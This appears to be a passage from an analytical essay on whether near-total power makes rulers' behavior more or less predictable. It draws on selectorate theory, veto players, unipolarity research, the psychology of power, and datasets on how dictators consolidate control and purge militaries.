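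If the leader needs 500 supporters instead, the challenger can offer each of them only $200,000, but a defector has a 50% chance of staying in the coalition. The offer is again worth $100,000. The incumbent now has to pay 500 people, which costs $50 million and leaves $50 million. In general, a leader with revenue *R*, a coalition of size *W* and a selectorate of size *S* keeps

R(1 − W/S)

The full theory also covers the choice between private rewards, which go only to supporters, and public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose $10 million would pay for a water system worth $20,000 to each resident. A leader with 100 essential supporters could instead give each of them $100,000 in cash, which they would prefer. With 10,000 essential supporters, the cash would come to only $1,000 each, so the water system would be a better way to keep them loyal. Under the theory, each leader would adopt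 the other's policy if they traded positions, even if neither cared about clean water.

McGovern points out a problem with the theory's account of dictators. In its equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing course), leaders always keep their promises to their supporters and stay in power indefinitely. Real leaders often fall, which defenders of the theory can explain by economic shocks or incompetence. They have more trouble explaining why many of the longest-lasting dictators exiled, imprisoned or killed the allies who had put them in power. Svolik's model can account for this because it includes a second equilibrium, in which the ruler breaks the agreement and the allies are too weak to respond.

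### One danger, several responses

Even if every ruler faces the same danger, they may respond differently. According to McGovern, a dictator can either share power and wealth with allies so that they don't want a new leader, or weaken them so that they can't install one. Purging allies increases the risk of a coup in the short run but lowers it later if the dictator survives. An observer who knows only that a ruler is under threat therefore can't predict which strategy the ruler will choose.

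Aristotle described two opposite ways to preserve a tyranny. The first relies on tyrants' traditional methods. In the second, the tyrant behaves more like a king, takes care of public money and avoids humiliating people. *Institutions as Signals* (Timoneda, 2020) argues that dictators in a weak position bring more people into the ruling coalition, which reduces the relative power of any plotters, and then create visible institutions to show how much support they have.

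An observer can better predict a ruler's response by asking when each response is safe. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, uses a model to predict that dictators will purge rivals when elites are temporarily less able to stage a coup, since a purge is then less likely to provoke one. This challenges the common assumption that dictators do most to weaken their rivals when the risk of a coup is highest. Koga expects purges just after a coup attempt, whether it failed or brought a new dictator to power, because elites then find it harder to coordinate. Data on military purges under 438 dictators from 1969 to 2003 strongly supported the prediction.

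This suggests that threatened rulers choose their actions by a similar rule, even when the actions differ. A ruler in great danger may look cooperative, then begin a purge a month after a failed coup. The purge would surprise someone who knows only the ruler's past conduct, but it might not surprise someone who is also watching how well the elites can coordinate.

Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, objects that research in this tradition pays too much attention to whether elites rebel and too little to how rulers choose among strategies. Cheung's example is Mahathir Mohamad, who became more dominant as prime minister of Malaysia from the mid-1980s, even though his party had strong rules and a long tradition of collective decision-making. He did so through personal appointments, rule changes and alternative policymaking channels. By the late 1990s he was able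 to survive a financial and political crisis and remove his deputy.

Mahathir's rise fits Svolik's account of a ruler gaining power in small steps. But it also supports Cheung's view that the strength of the elites doesn't determine what a ruler will do. Two rulers facing equally strong parties could seek more power in different ways, and one might not seek it at all.

### Why the likeness could fade

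If the danger of being overthrown makes rulers act alike, they should act most alike while their allies can still remove them, and could become less alike once that danger has passed. Contested autocrats who break an agreement too openly risk losing office, so they have few safe options. Established autocrats can survive a wider range of behavior, including more mistakes.

Selectorate theory supports the same conclusion. It predicts how much a leader has to spend on supporters, but the simplified model doesn't predict what the leader does with the rest. The rest is 50% of revenue if the coalition is half the size of the selectorate, 90% if it is a tenth and 99% if it is a hundredth. An observer could correctly predict that a personal autocrat will keep nearly all the revenue without knowing whether it will go to palaces, an army or a new capital.

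The argument differs most from instrumental convergence on this point. Under both, we would expect a ruler one small step from safety to grab more power, like the ruler in the earlier example after two grabs. But if rulers act alike because they are in danger, threatened rulers with no prospect of total power should act alike too. If they act alike because power is useful, even rulers who are already safe should keep reaching for more. One way to test this is with data on the order in which rulers take particular steps. Another is to compare the same person under different constraints. The clearest case may be Leopold II, who was a constitutional king in Belgium while he ruled the Congo without such limits.

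The prediction is hard to test partly because no dictator is inherently secure, as Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) write. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* describes research suggesting that elites change their methods as a ruler becomes more dominant. They start with coups that replace only the leader, then try coups that change the whole regime, and turn to assassination when even those are too risky. Established autocrats might therefore keep protecting themselves in similar ways, such as surrounding themselves with trusted guards, while their policies diverge.

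Some similarities may even grow with power. Baturo (2025) notes in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric* that many scholars think a leader's cult is an inevitable result of concentrated power and becomes showier as the leader gains more of it. This counts against the simplest version of the prediction, although a cult also depends on officials who praise the leader to protect themselves. Those officials are in more danger as the ruler becomes safer, so fear could still explain why their speeches sound alike.

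A ruler who faces no threats can still be predictable. McGovern contrasts models of threatened dictators with the economist Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit", a ruler so secure that domestic politics doesn't matter. Olson assumes that this ruler wants to extract as much wealth as possible over a long reign, and concludes that he will take only part of what people produce so that they keep producing. Olson can make this prediction because he has specified what the ruler wants, and an observer needs to know a ruler's goals much more when there is no threat.

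### Whether rulers want to stay above all

The main objection to these models is that much of the similarity in rulers' behavior comes from the models' assumptions. Gehlbach and colleagues write that the "overarching desire of all governments is to stay in power", and Koga likewise assumes that political leaders mainly want to stay in office. If every ruler in a model wants the same thing, it isn't surprising that they act alike. Egorov and Sonin leave emotions, religion, culture and psychology out of their survey, though they say the omission doesn't mean these factors are unimportant. Song, in *Trends in Political Science Research*, reports that some recent studies of elites in autocracies have shifted their emphasis from rational calculation to chance, routine and non-rational decisions.

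The usual reply is that even rulers who don't value power for its own sake need to stay in office to achieve most of their other aims. A deposed ruler can't continue a revolution, enrich relatives or keep a rival group out of power. Rulers also have their own safety to protect, since, as Koga notes, dictators who lose office typically end up in prison, in exile or dead.

This is a good reply for most contested rulers, but it has limits. Gallow's point about billionaires, that something can be useful for nearly every goal without being worth every sacrifice, also applies here. Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu imposed an austerity program that brought nearly a decade of severe shortages. In December 1989 riots spread, the army stopped using force against the population, and a military court had him executed. He may have valued the program more than his own safety, or he may have misjudged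 the danger. Either way, an observer who assumed he would do whatever best protected his rule would have expected him to relax the program in time.

The reply is also least useful for predicting what established autocrats will do. They may want to stay in office as much as anyone, but they can usually do so under many different policies, so an observer can't infer from that motive which policy they will choose.

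## The case that unchecked power makes behavior harder to predict

According to the third position, the behavior of a ruler whom nobody can remove is hard to predict because it depends on the ruler's own wishes, beliefs and moods. Parliaments, courts, coalition partners and rival states each rule out some of what a leader might do, so an observer can often forecast a constrained leader's behavior without knowing much about the leader. Without those limits, the observer has to know what the ruler wants, believes and feels to make a forecast.

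Constraint in this sense includes more than the danger of overthrow. A senate that rejects a president's bill makes the result easier to predict, even if the president is in no danger of losing office.

### How vetoes hold policy in place

The standard theory of such limits comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis. His *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before policy can change. In the United States these are the president, the House and the Senate, and in much of Western Europe they are the parties in the governing coalition. The *winset* is the set of policies that every veto player would accept in place of the current one. When the winset is small, large changes are impossible, which Tsebelis calls policy stability.

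Suppose tax policy is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and now stands at 4. Two parties, one that wants it at 2 and one that wants it at 9, must both agree to any change, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The first will accept only a move to somewhere between 0 and 4, and the second only a move above 4, so policy stays at 4. An observer can predict this knowing only that the parties' ideals are on opposite sides of 4.

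If one ruler has sole control, policy moves to that ruler's ideal point. If the observer knows only that this point lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, the standard deviation of the forecast (a measure of how far results typically fall from the average) is 10/√12, or about 2.9, compared with 0 in the two-party case.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the observer knew something about the parties and nothing about the ruler. If the observer is equally ignorant about the parties, their ideal points could independently be anywhere on the scale. Assume also that a coin toss decides which party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The parties land on opposite sides of 4 in 48% of cases, and policy doesn't move. Otherwise it does, and the standard deviation of policy across all cases is about 1.9. Sharing power still makes policy easier to forecast, but by much less than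 in the first comparison. If the observer knows that the sole ruler wants 7, there is no uncertainty.

Tsebelis makes the same qualification, writing that we can predict policy quite well if we know what the veto players want, where policy stands now and who makes the proposals. Who makes the proposals matters only when policy can change. If tax policy in the example started at 1, both parties would want to raise it, and the first would accept anything up to 3. Policy would move to 2 if the first party made the proposal and to about 3 if the second did. Observers rarely know all this, so Tsebelis mostly predicts whether policy can change much, which takes less information than predicting where it will go.

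Tsebelis argues that countries with many veto players *will* have stable policy, while countries with one *may* have unstable policy, since a sole ruler who likes the current policy will leave it alone. He applies this to budgets, where several veto players tend to preserve the deficits a country is used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

More vetoes can make behavior less predictable in two ways. First, a group can be harder to predict than a person. Suppose one legislator ranks three tax plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A, so the winner depends on the order of the votes. A sole ruler with a settled ranking would choose the same plan regardless of the order. Second, blocked policy can destabilize the government. Tsebelis expects parliamentary governments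 that can't change policy to fall more often, and suggests that a deadlocked presidential system may give way to military rule. In that case, vetoes make policy easier to predict for a while but make it harder to predict who will govern.

### Evidence from constitutions

France's electoral system is easy to change because it is set by ordinary law. The country switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back to plurality voting in 1986. In Greece, by contrast, a new electoral law applies to the next election only if two-thirds of parliament supports it. Otherwise it takes effect at the election after that.

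Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, looked for this pattern in constitutional amendments across 94 democracies. He scored how hard each constitution is to amend, mainly by adding up the share of votes needed in each elected body that must approve an amendment, plus 0.50 for a referendum. The scores run from 0.5 to 1.51. Greece scores 1.10 because two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, one by three-fifths (0.60) and the other by a simple majority (0.50).

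Tsebelis argued that a constitution that is hard to amend will have few amendments whatever politicians want, while one that is easy to amend may have many or few. He therefore predicted that stricter amendment rules would reduce both the average rate of amendment and how much that rate varies between countries. To separate major amendments from minor ones, he asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into three grades of significance, and he graded them himself when no expert replied.

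On average, the countries amended their constitutions about once every four years. Where amending was one standard deviation harder, amendments were about a third of a standard deviation less frequent. For all amendments together, Tsebelis found little evidence that the variation in frequency between countries also depended on difficulty (p = 0.23, so chance alone could easily produce a pattern this strong). The evidence was much stronger for significant amendments (p = 0.001), and stronger still for exceptionally significant ones.

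This is fairly direct support for the view that weaker constraints make behavior more variable, at least for important decisions. Part of the pattern is almost automatic, since no country can have fewer than zero amendments and countries that rarely amend their constitutions will bunch together near zero. But that bunching also makes their behavior easier to predict. A more serious limitation is that the data cover only democracies, because Tsebelis left out dictatorships, whose rulers may ignore the constitution. He therefore compared tightly constrained governments with loosely constrained ones, and applying his findings to rulers with no constraints is an extrapolation. He also measured how often constitutions changed, not what the changes were.

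Other scholars doubt that amendment rules matter much. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied up to 790 constitutions, from both dictatorships and democracies, and found no significant effect of these rules on how often countries amend their constitutions. They emphasize a country's "amendment culture" instead. Tsebelis replies that they measured culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which could hide the effect of the rules, and that including dictatorships adds many rules that nobody follows.

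Research on ordinary laws also suggests that vetoes mainly block large changes. Tsebelis cites a study of US federal legislation which found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%, had no substantial effect on the number of moderately important laws, and was associated with more trivial ones. So an observer of a constrained government can be fairly confident that it won't make dramatic changes, but have little idea which smaller changes to expect.

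### What a sole superpower does with its freedom

Scholars of international relations faced a similar question after the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only superpower, or *unipole*. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) explains that the distribution of power among states narrows their choices and rewards some kinds of behavior over others. It was less clear what a state would do when no rival could match it.

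They describe two opposite predictions about public goods, such as an open world economy or a stable security order. A unipole might provide more of them, because it has the resources and can now shape the whole world. Or it might provide less, because no rival threatens it and it can push the costs onto others. Both predictions start from the country's unmatched power, so choosing between them requires knowing something else about the country.

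In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) argues that the most powerful state has the most to gain from the existing order and should want to preserve it. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton mostly did so. Jervis found it puzzling that George W. Bush, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, instead set out to transform the world through preventive war and the spread of democracy. The United States was the sole superpower under all three presidents, so its position alone can't explain the change.

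Jervis attributes Bush's new approach to foreign policy after the September 11 attacks partly to his personality and religious convictions. He says Bush had no deeply rooted views on foreign policy before the attacks and adopted the new approach within days. If so, even someone who knew Bush's opinions well on September 10 would have predicted his policy poorly. When an unconstrained leader's wishes change, there may be little to slow the effect on policy.

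In a 2009 special issue of World Politics, Jack Snyder, Robert Shapiro and Yaeli Bloch-Elkon suggest how power gave ideas like these more influence. When a country is militarily dominant, the immediate harms of war look manageable. The other harms are indirect and appear only later, so people can interpret them in very different ways. That allowed a group with strong ideological views to shape the response to the attacks. A weaker country might have had the same ideologues, but the prospect of a quick defeat would have made their plans harder to defend.

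However, Jervis doesn't attribute the policy to Bush alone. Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld had very different personalities from Bush's, and they helped shape it too. Jervis also argues that dominance itself encouraged the policy, because the United States had no rival to stop it and distant disturbances might threaten its worldwide interests. He expected some of the urge to transform the world to outlast Bush. Ikenberry and his co-authors note that almost all earlier research had assumed the leading state would be satisfied. If that assumption was wrong, scholars may have been surprised because their theory was poor, not because a unipole is inherently hard to predict.

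Some American behavior also changed very little. Michael Mastanduno, in the same issue of World Politics, finds "striking consistency" in how the United States acted in the world economy before and after the Soviet collapse. The United States kept building the international system while taking special privileges within it. It had less success after the collapse, because countries that no longer needed protection from the Soviet Union had less reason to give way.

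In a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Unipolarity is what states make of it*, Martha Finnemore calls unipolarity "a condition of minimum constraint" but observes that the United States often failed to get what it wanted. Because more freedom to act is not the same as more control over results, a forecaster may be uncertain both about what a dominant state will try to do and about whether other countries will cooperate enough for it to work.

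The comparison with an unchecked ruler is also inexact. The Soviet collapse removed an important external check on American presidents, but they still answer to Congress and voters. Jervis doubted that the public would support Bush's project for long if it became costly.

### Whether power brings out personality

Psychologists have studied a smaller version of the same question, often by giving some participants control over other people's rewards. Overbeck (2010) reviews this research in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power* and concludes that power seems to make people express their own dispositions and preferences, while people without power adapt more to the situation and to what others expect. This conclusion draws on work by Serena Chen, Adam Galinsky and others. Ana Guinote and colleagues also found that powerful people focus their attention on whatever serves their current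 goals.

How these results affect prediction depends on how well the observer knows the powerful person. Suppose three managers would like to raise pay by 2%, 5% and 8%, but company rules require all of them to give 5%. If the company drops the rule, a stranger who doesn't know which manager is in charge can no longer predict the raise exactly, and the possible raises have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. An assistant who knows which manager is in charge and what that manager prefers can still predict the raise exactly. The assistant's forecast gets worse only if power also makes each manager less consistent from one day to the next. The finding about dispositions supports the claim that powerful people differ more from each other, but it doesn't show that they become more erratic. It might even mean that people who know them well can predict them better.

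Power also seems to affect different people in some of the same ways. Overbeck reports that powerful people tend to pay more attention to rewards, notice risks less and prefer action to waiting. An observer could use this to predict that someone who gains power will become bolder, though it's less useful for predicting what they will be bold about.

The kind of power may matter too. In an experiment David Kipnis published in 1972, people who could reward and punish subordinates used harsher tactics and thought less of their subordinates than people with only formal authority did. Overbeck notes that East Asian traditions associate power more with responsibility than with privilege, so results from Western participants may not apply everywhere.

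We should be cautious about this evidence. All of it predates the large replication projects of the 2010s, in which many well-known findings in social psychology failed to hold up. Findings based on priming did especially badly, and studies of power often primed it by asking participants to remember a time when they had power over someone, which is very different from commanding an army.

Overbeck also notes that psychologists have often studied power as if it were absolute, with one person wholly dependent and the other wholly free. In practice, powerful people may feel very constrained by others' expectations or their own shortcomings, but observers tend to see them as unconstrained and to explain their actions by their character. Some of the apparent link between a dictator's personality and his policies may therefore come from how outsiders explain events. These experiments make it plausible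 that freedom from constraint lets personal differences show, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in rulers.

### Why seeking power can be predictable when its use is not

The first position, that approaching total power makes behavior predictable, and the third, that it makes behavior unpredictable, can both be true if they describe different stages. We can show this with Tarsney's assumptions about an agent with unknown goals, especially that the observer has no reason to think the agent favors one outcome over another. Tarsney uses these assumptions to study whether agents seek power, but they also have implications for what agents do once they have it.

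Suppose a country will adopt one of four policies, each with a 25% chance. An agent can leave the matter to chance or, without penalty, take total power and choose the policy itself. Every agent that cares about the result takes power, because its favorite policy is better than an even gamble on all four. An observer can predict that choice with certainty, so its entropy is zero. The agent then picks its favorite policy, and by symmetry each policy is equally likely to be the favorite, so the observer's uncertainty about the policy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. With *n* options it is log₂ *n*, or about 6.6 bits for a hundred.

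In this example, the policy was just as uncertain before the agent gained power, because an even chance of each of the four policies also gives 2 bits of entropy. Power makes the result harder to predict only if constraints had favored some policies over others. Suppose existing institutions give one policy an 85% chance and the other three 5% each, for an entropy of about 0.85 bits. Every agent that cares about the result would still accept total power if it could have it without giving anything up, and uncertainty about the policy would then rise to 2 bits.

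If seeking power is risky, an observer can learn something about an agent from its attempt. Suppose a bid for power has a one-in-five chance of failing and leaving the agent with its least favorite policy. An agent that wants the policy with the 85% chance does better by waiting, so an agent that bids must want one of the other three. Those three are equally likely, which leaves about 1.58 bits of uncertainty about how the agent will use the power. But the observer can no longer be sure that an agent will bid, because that now depends on its goals.

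An observer can learn about a ruler's goals from the ruler's record, ideology and supporters, and Tarsney doesn't argue that real goals are random. If that knowledge justifies giving one policy a 70% chance of being the ruler's favorite and the other three 10% each, uncertainty about how the ruler will use total power falls from 2 bits to about 1.36. It falls to zero if the observer knows the favorite for certain.

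The model also ends with a single choice, while a real ruler has to hold on to power to keep using it. Some uses of power, such as watching the army, may therefore stay predictable because they serve almost any goal. The derivation applies best to decisions that barely affect the ruler's survival, where the ruler's own preferences can matter most.

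## Do rulers take the same steps toward personal control?

If near-total power attracts actors with almost any goal, or if fear of overthrow leaves rulers few safe options, rulers with different aims should take similar steps toward personal control. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda traced the steps of 466 dictators between 1950 and 2010. They split the eight items in the Geddes, Wright and Frantz index into four moves to control the party and public offices and four to control the military and security forces. For each group, they recorded which move a dictator made first.

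| First move | Dictators | Made it in their first year | Average time in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Party and offices** | | | |
| Give offices to loyalists | 166 | 83% | 12.6 years |
| Create a new party | 17 | 24% | 8.2 years |
| Turn the party into a rubber stamp | 13 | 69% | 11.1 years |
| Control the party executive | 13 | 46% | 14.0 years |
| **Military and security forces** | | | |
| Promote loyal officers | 139 | 84% | 9.3 years |
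| Control the security apparatus | 42 | 81% | 11.5 years |
| Create a paramilitary force | 10 | 70% | 12.5 years |
| Purge officers | 7 | 100% | 3.7 years |
| Promote loyal officers and control the security apparatus | 46 | 91% | 12.5 years |
| Promote loyal officers and purge others | 43 | 95% | 8.9 years |

For party and offices, loyalty appointments account for 79% of the first moves in the table, and an observer's uncertainty is about 1.06 bits out of a possible 2. Military first moves vary more. The most common one, promoting loyal officers, accounts for 48% of them, and the uncertainty is about 2.05 bits out of a possible 2.58.

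Much of that extra variety comes from the pairs. Dictators promoted loyal officers, alone or along with another move, in 228 of the 287 military openings, also 79%. So an observer can predict that a new dictator will promote loyal officers about as confidently as they can predict that he will give offices to loyalists. It's harder to predict what else he will do to the army in the same year. Because the data are yearly, the two moves in a pair could be months apart.

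These figures leave out many dictators. Of the 466, 231 never made a move over the party or offices, and 113 never made one over the military. The table also omits rarer combinations, which by subtraction account for about 26 dictators for party and offices and 66 for the military. Adding "no move" and "some other combination" to the lists raises the uncertainty to about 1.73 bits out of 2.58 for party and offices, and 2.59 out of 3 for the military. These values are closer to the uncertainty an observer faces on a dictator's first day, when nobody knows whether he will last long enough to make a move.

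Loyalty appointments are also a weak warning sign. Elected presidents fill their cabinets with supporters too, and some dictators go no further. Lee Kuan Yew, who ruled Singapore for 25 years after independence, promoted loyal officers but made none of the other seven moves. Fidel Castro gave offices to loyalists in 1959, his first year in power, and two years later merged Cuba's revolutionary factions into a new organization under his leadership. An observer who saw only the appointments would have had trouble telling which man was building personal rule.

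### Whether later steps are easier to predict

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's figures suggest that dictators' second moves toward personal control are less alike than their first. We might expect the opposite if behavior became more predictable as rulers approached total power. Among dictators who began by giving offices to loyalists and then made one other move involving the party, 28 created a new party, 7 turned the existing party into a rubber stamp and 5 took control of its executive. The uncertainty in this second move is about 1.17 bits out of a possible 1.58, or 74% of the maximum, compared with 53% for first moves.

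The military figures show the same pattern. After promoting loyal officers, 20 dictators purged other officers, 11 took control of the security apparatus and 4 created a paramilitary force. The uncertainty about this next step is 85% of the maximum, compared with 61% for first moves if we leave out the pairs.

We shouldn't read too much into this, because the groups are small and dictators who have already made the most common move can only choose among less common ones. Most dictators who began with loyalty appointments also never made a separate second move. Still, nothing here suggests that rulers' steps become more alike as they gain power.

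The timing of a ruler's second step is harder to predict than that of the first. More than four-fifths of dictators who began by appointing loyalists did so in their first year. Those who then created a party did so six years later on average, and those who took control of the party executive did so about fifteen years later. Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay appointed loyalists in his third year and took full control of his party in his thirteenth.

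Knowing how a ruler came to power helps predict which step they take first. Of the 17 dictators who began by creating a party, 76% had taken power in a coup, and many were officers who had no party of their own. Those who began by taking control of the security apparatus had most often come to power through elections. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda suggest that these leaders had a weaker hold on the army and needed to reduce the risk of a coup.

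### Why purging first looks so dangerous

The seven dictators who began with a purge alone lasted 3.7 years on average, compared with 8.8 years for all dictators. The 29 who made a purge their second military move lasted about 16 years. Eight of those 29 had started by both promoting loyal officers and taking control of the security apparatus, and they lasted nearly 23 years.

These averages can't show that rulers should secure their position before they purge anyone, though that may be good advice. Dictators who purged second did so about six years after their first move, so only those who survived that long could be in this group. The early purgers may also have acted because they were in trouble, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda call them "probably desperate".

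Individual cases don't settle the question either. Moussa Dadis Camara of Guinea made all four military moves in 2009 and lost power after about a year. King Faisal of Saudi Arabia also made all four, but he waited until his eleventh year to purge officers and ruled for 14 years. But Faisal, unlike Camara, had inherited an established regime.

### Predicting this year's tactics from last year's

Cheung studies whether the tactics a ruler uses in one year help predict those of the next. Cheung sorts tactics into three families, from the least to the most disruptive to the balance of power:

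- *Personnel management* means purging individuals or moving ministers between posts.
- *Institutional restructuring* means creating a new party, or a paramilitary force that can counterbalance the army.
- *Appropriation* means taking several top posts or putting relatives in power.

In any year, a ruler either does or doesn't use each family, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, or "states". Cheung then fits a Markov model, which estimates the probability of each state next year from the current state alone:

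P(state *j* next year | state *i* this year)

The model does not take into account anything that happened earlier, so a ruler who has used all three families for twenty years gets the same forecast as one who started using them this year.

Cheung finds that rulers usually move in small steps. A ruler using none of the tactics has a 68.4% chance of still using none a year later and a 28.1% chance of using personnel management alone. The other six combinations of tactics have a combined probability of 3.5%. Rulers also rarely start or stop institutional restructuring. The average probability of any such move is 1.8%, compared with 11.9% for moves among the combinations without restructuring and 16.7% among those with it.

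A ruler who uses all three families has a 92.9% chance of doing so again the next year. If the process ran indefinitely, rulers would spend 79.8% of their time using all three.

At first sight, this is good evidence that rulers become more predictable as they gain control. When a ruler uses none of the tactics, an observer has between 1.06 and 1.15 bits of uncertainty about next year's state, depending on how the remaining 3.5% is divided among the six other states. When a ruler uses all three families of tactics, the uncertainty is only 0.37 to 0.57 bits.

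### How much of this is inertia

Part of the difference comes from how Cheung records the tactics. Once a ruler creates a paramilitary force, Cheung counts that ruler as restructuring institutions in every later year that the force exists, even if the ruler does nothing more. Personal titles can also last for years without any new decision. So the 92.9% partly measures how long the results of old decisions survive.

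*Purging Militaries*, which introduces a dataset of military purges, describes a similar problem in the Geddes, Wright and Frantz data. Once those researchers mark a ruler as having purged officers, they normally keep that mark for the rest of the ruler's tenure. Stalin therefore counts as a purger in every year of his rule, whether or not he purged anyone that year. The problem affects Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's results less, because they look only at when each kind of move first appears.

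The 79.8% figure describes rulers who never die or lose office, because Cheung's model has no state for losing office. Rulers in the fully consolidated state have a 7.1% chance of leaving it each year, so an average stay there would last about 14 years, longer than the average dictator's entire time in office. In Cheung's data, rulers are in that state in only about a fifth of the years, or a sixth if we calculate the share from Cheung's counts.

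Those counts also allow a more direct test of whether rulers come to resemble each other. In their first year, 84 rulers used none of the tactics, 68 used only personnel management, 73 used only appropriation and 78 used both. Another 25 used one of the four combinations that include restructuring. An observer who knows only that someone is a new dictator therefore has about 2.37 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 3, about which combination that ruler uses. Across all years in office, the figure is 2.35 bits, so dictators are hardly more alike over their whole careers than when they start.

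An observer can therefore predict a dictator's tactics fairly well from what he did the year before, but not from the fact that he is a dictator or has been one for a while. The argument that power attracts actors with almost any goal depends on predicting behavior from position or time in power, because it is meant to work when the observer knows little about the person.

The first-year figures also cast some doubt on the idea that rulers work up to the most disruptive tactics. About half of the rulers appropriated posts or put relatives in power in their first year. Some of them probably inherited several titles with the job, although Cheung tries to separate what rulers do from what they inherit.

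Cheung argues that one tactic makes the next one easier, as when reshuffling ministers keeps them from organizing against the ruler. But the model doesn't rule out other explanations. An aggressive ruler might use many tactics every year even if one didn't make the next easier, and a ruler who faces repeated plots might keep using tactics in response. Cheung leaves the effects of outside shocks and crises for later work.

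The dissertation also reports some numbers inconsistently. It gives the sample as 386 leaders in 113 countries in one place and 363 leaders in 128 countries in another. It gives the chance of moving from no tactics to personnel management alone as both 28.1% and 26.2%. These differences wouldn't change the finding that rulers usually take small steps, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact probabilities.

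### Sadat's path and Saddam Hussein's

Cheung uses two presidents to show how the strength of the people around a ruler affects his tactics. Anwar Sadat became president of Egypt in 1970 after Gamal Abdel Nasser died suddenly. The leaders of the ruling party, the Arab Socialist Union, picked him because he seemed weak. They set conditions, including an end to one-man rule and majority votes on all key issues. Two months later, the party's executive committee rejected his economic program by twelve votes to three.

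Sadat at first avoided confrontation. He chose a prime minister with no political following and quietly promised top jobs to men just below the leadership, including the military chief of staff, who was to become war minister. In May 1971 he purged his main rivals, citing a coup plot, and gave their jobs to his new allies. Over the next two years he kept reshuffling and purging the party's leaders so that none of them could build a stable following. He dissolved the party in 1977 and founded his own the next year.

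Saddam Hussein moved much faster than Sadat after becoming president of Iraq on July 16, 1979. He took four other top posts at once, including prime minister and commander of the armed forces. Six days later, at a conference of the ruling Baath Party, he accused 66 members of conspiring against him and had them led away in front of a camera. Cheung argues that Saddam could move faster because his colleagues could no longer stop him, while Sadat's powerful colleagues still could.

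This explanation is plausible, but the contrast depends on when we start counting. Saddam had already been Iraq's second most powerful man for a decade. In 1977 he added the rest of the party's leadership to the country's highest governing council, which then gave control of oil policy to a committee that he chaired. He had also obtained a general's rank without serving in the army. If we count from 1969, when he became the council's deputy chairman, Saddam took about ten years to gain full control, compared with eight for Sadat. Sadat's rise also wasn't especially gradual, since he purged his strongest rivals within eight months of Nasser's death.

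The same problem affects any dataset that starts when a ruler formally takes office. Some of the dictators who seem to have made several moves at once in their first year may have been preparing for much longer.

Saddam's rise also shows that observers can predict a ruler's general direction even when they can't predict the details. By 1977, many people expected him to succeed the ailing president, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, and some thought he already ran the country. The scale of the 1979 purge still surprised observers inside and outside Iraq. The victims included Adnan al-Hamdani, an old ally whom Saddam had just made deputy prime minister.

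Saddam kept taking steps toward personal control long after he had defeated his rivals. He created a new guard force in 1992 and another paramilitary force, the Fedayeen Saddam, in 1995, even though one of his favorite generals warned that the Fedayeen could cause trouble with the existing security services. We would expect this if even a safe ruler finds more power useful. But Iraq had recently lost the Gulf War, so Saddam may not have felt safe. Cheung also mentions the view that these forces were part of Saddam's personality cult.

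### When rulers purge their armies

*Purging Militaries* covers 1,007 purges under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005. It extends earlier data by Jun Koga Sudduth, who also modeled when dictators purge. In an average year, a dictatorship had an 18% chance of at least one military purge in Latin America and a 24% to 26% chance in the other regions. A forecaster who always predicted no purge would therefore have been right about three-quarters of the time, and knowing the region would have helped very little.

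Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, by contrast, find that few dictators begin with a purge. Much of the difference comes from definitions. *Purging Militaries* counts dismissals, demotions and forced resignations as purges. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda count only imprisonment or killing without a fair trial, and they treat forced retirements as a kind of loyalty appointment. If a new ruler's first step is to retire ten generals from a rival ethnic group and give their jobs to friends, *Purging Militaries* would count it as a purge, while Escribà-Folch and Timoneda would count it as loyalty appointments.

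Even under the narrower definition, 50 of the 287 military openings in the table (17%) included a purge, so beginning with a purge is unusual but not extremely rare.

Past purges might help an observer predict new ones. *Purging Militaries* reports that leaders who purged at least once did so in more than 25% of their years in office on average, compared with about 14% for all civilian and rebel leaders. It suggests that leaders who have purged once are more likely to purge again. But we would see a gap like this even if all rulers were equally likely to purge. Suppose every ruler governs for five years and has the same 14% chance of a purge each year. About 47% of them would never purge. Among the rest, the average rate would be 0.14/0.53, or about 26%, because we left out everyone with a rate of zero. To show that purges lead to more purges, researchers would need to compare rulers after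 their first purge with similar rulers who haven't purged.

It is also unclear whether rulers purge more as they gain personal power. *Purging Militaries* lists the leaders who purged their armies more than seven times and finds that about half of them led regimes that Geddes and her colleagues classify as personalist. The list also includes Mao, Boris Yeltsin and King Hussein of Jordan. Because it ranks leaders by total purges, those who stayed in office for a long time are more likely to appear on it.

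*Personalism and purges* (Ishiyama, Breuning and Kim, 2024) used data on 109 autocracies from 1946 to 2008 and found that personalist regimes were no more likely to purge than others. When it treated personalism as a matter of degree, more personalist regimes had fewer purges and more co-optation, in which rulers win people over with benefits or positions. One possible reason is that a ruler who has already removed his rivals has fewer people left to purge. Another is that successful co-optation made him dominant in the first place. Either way, observers who expect a ruler to purge more as he gains power will often be wrong.

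### After a failed coup

A failed coup is one of the better clues to when a ruler will tighten control. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain that the ruler learns from it that the danger is real, which gives him a reason to act. The threat of another coup also becomes less credible for a while, which gives him the opportunity. This fits Koga's findings on purges.

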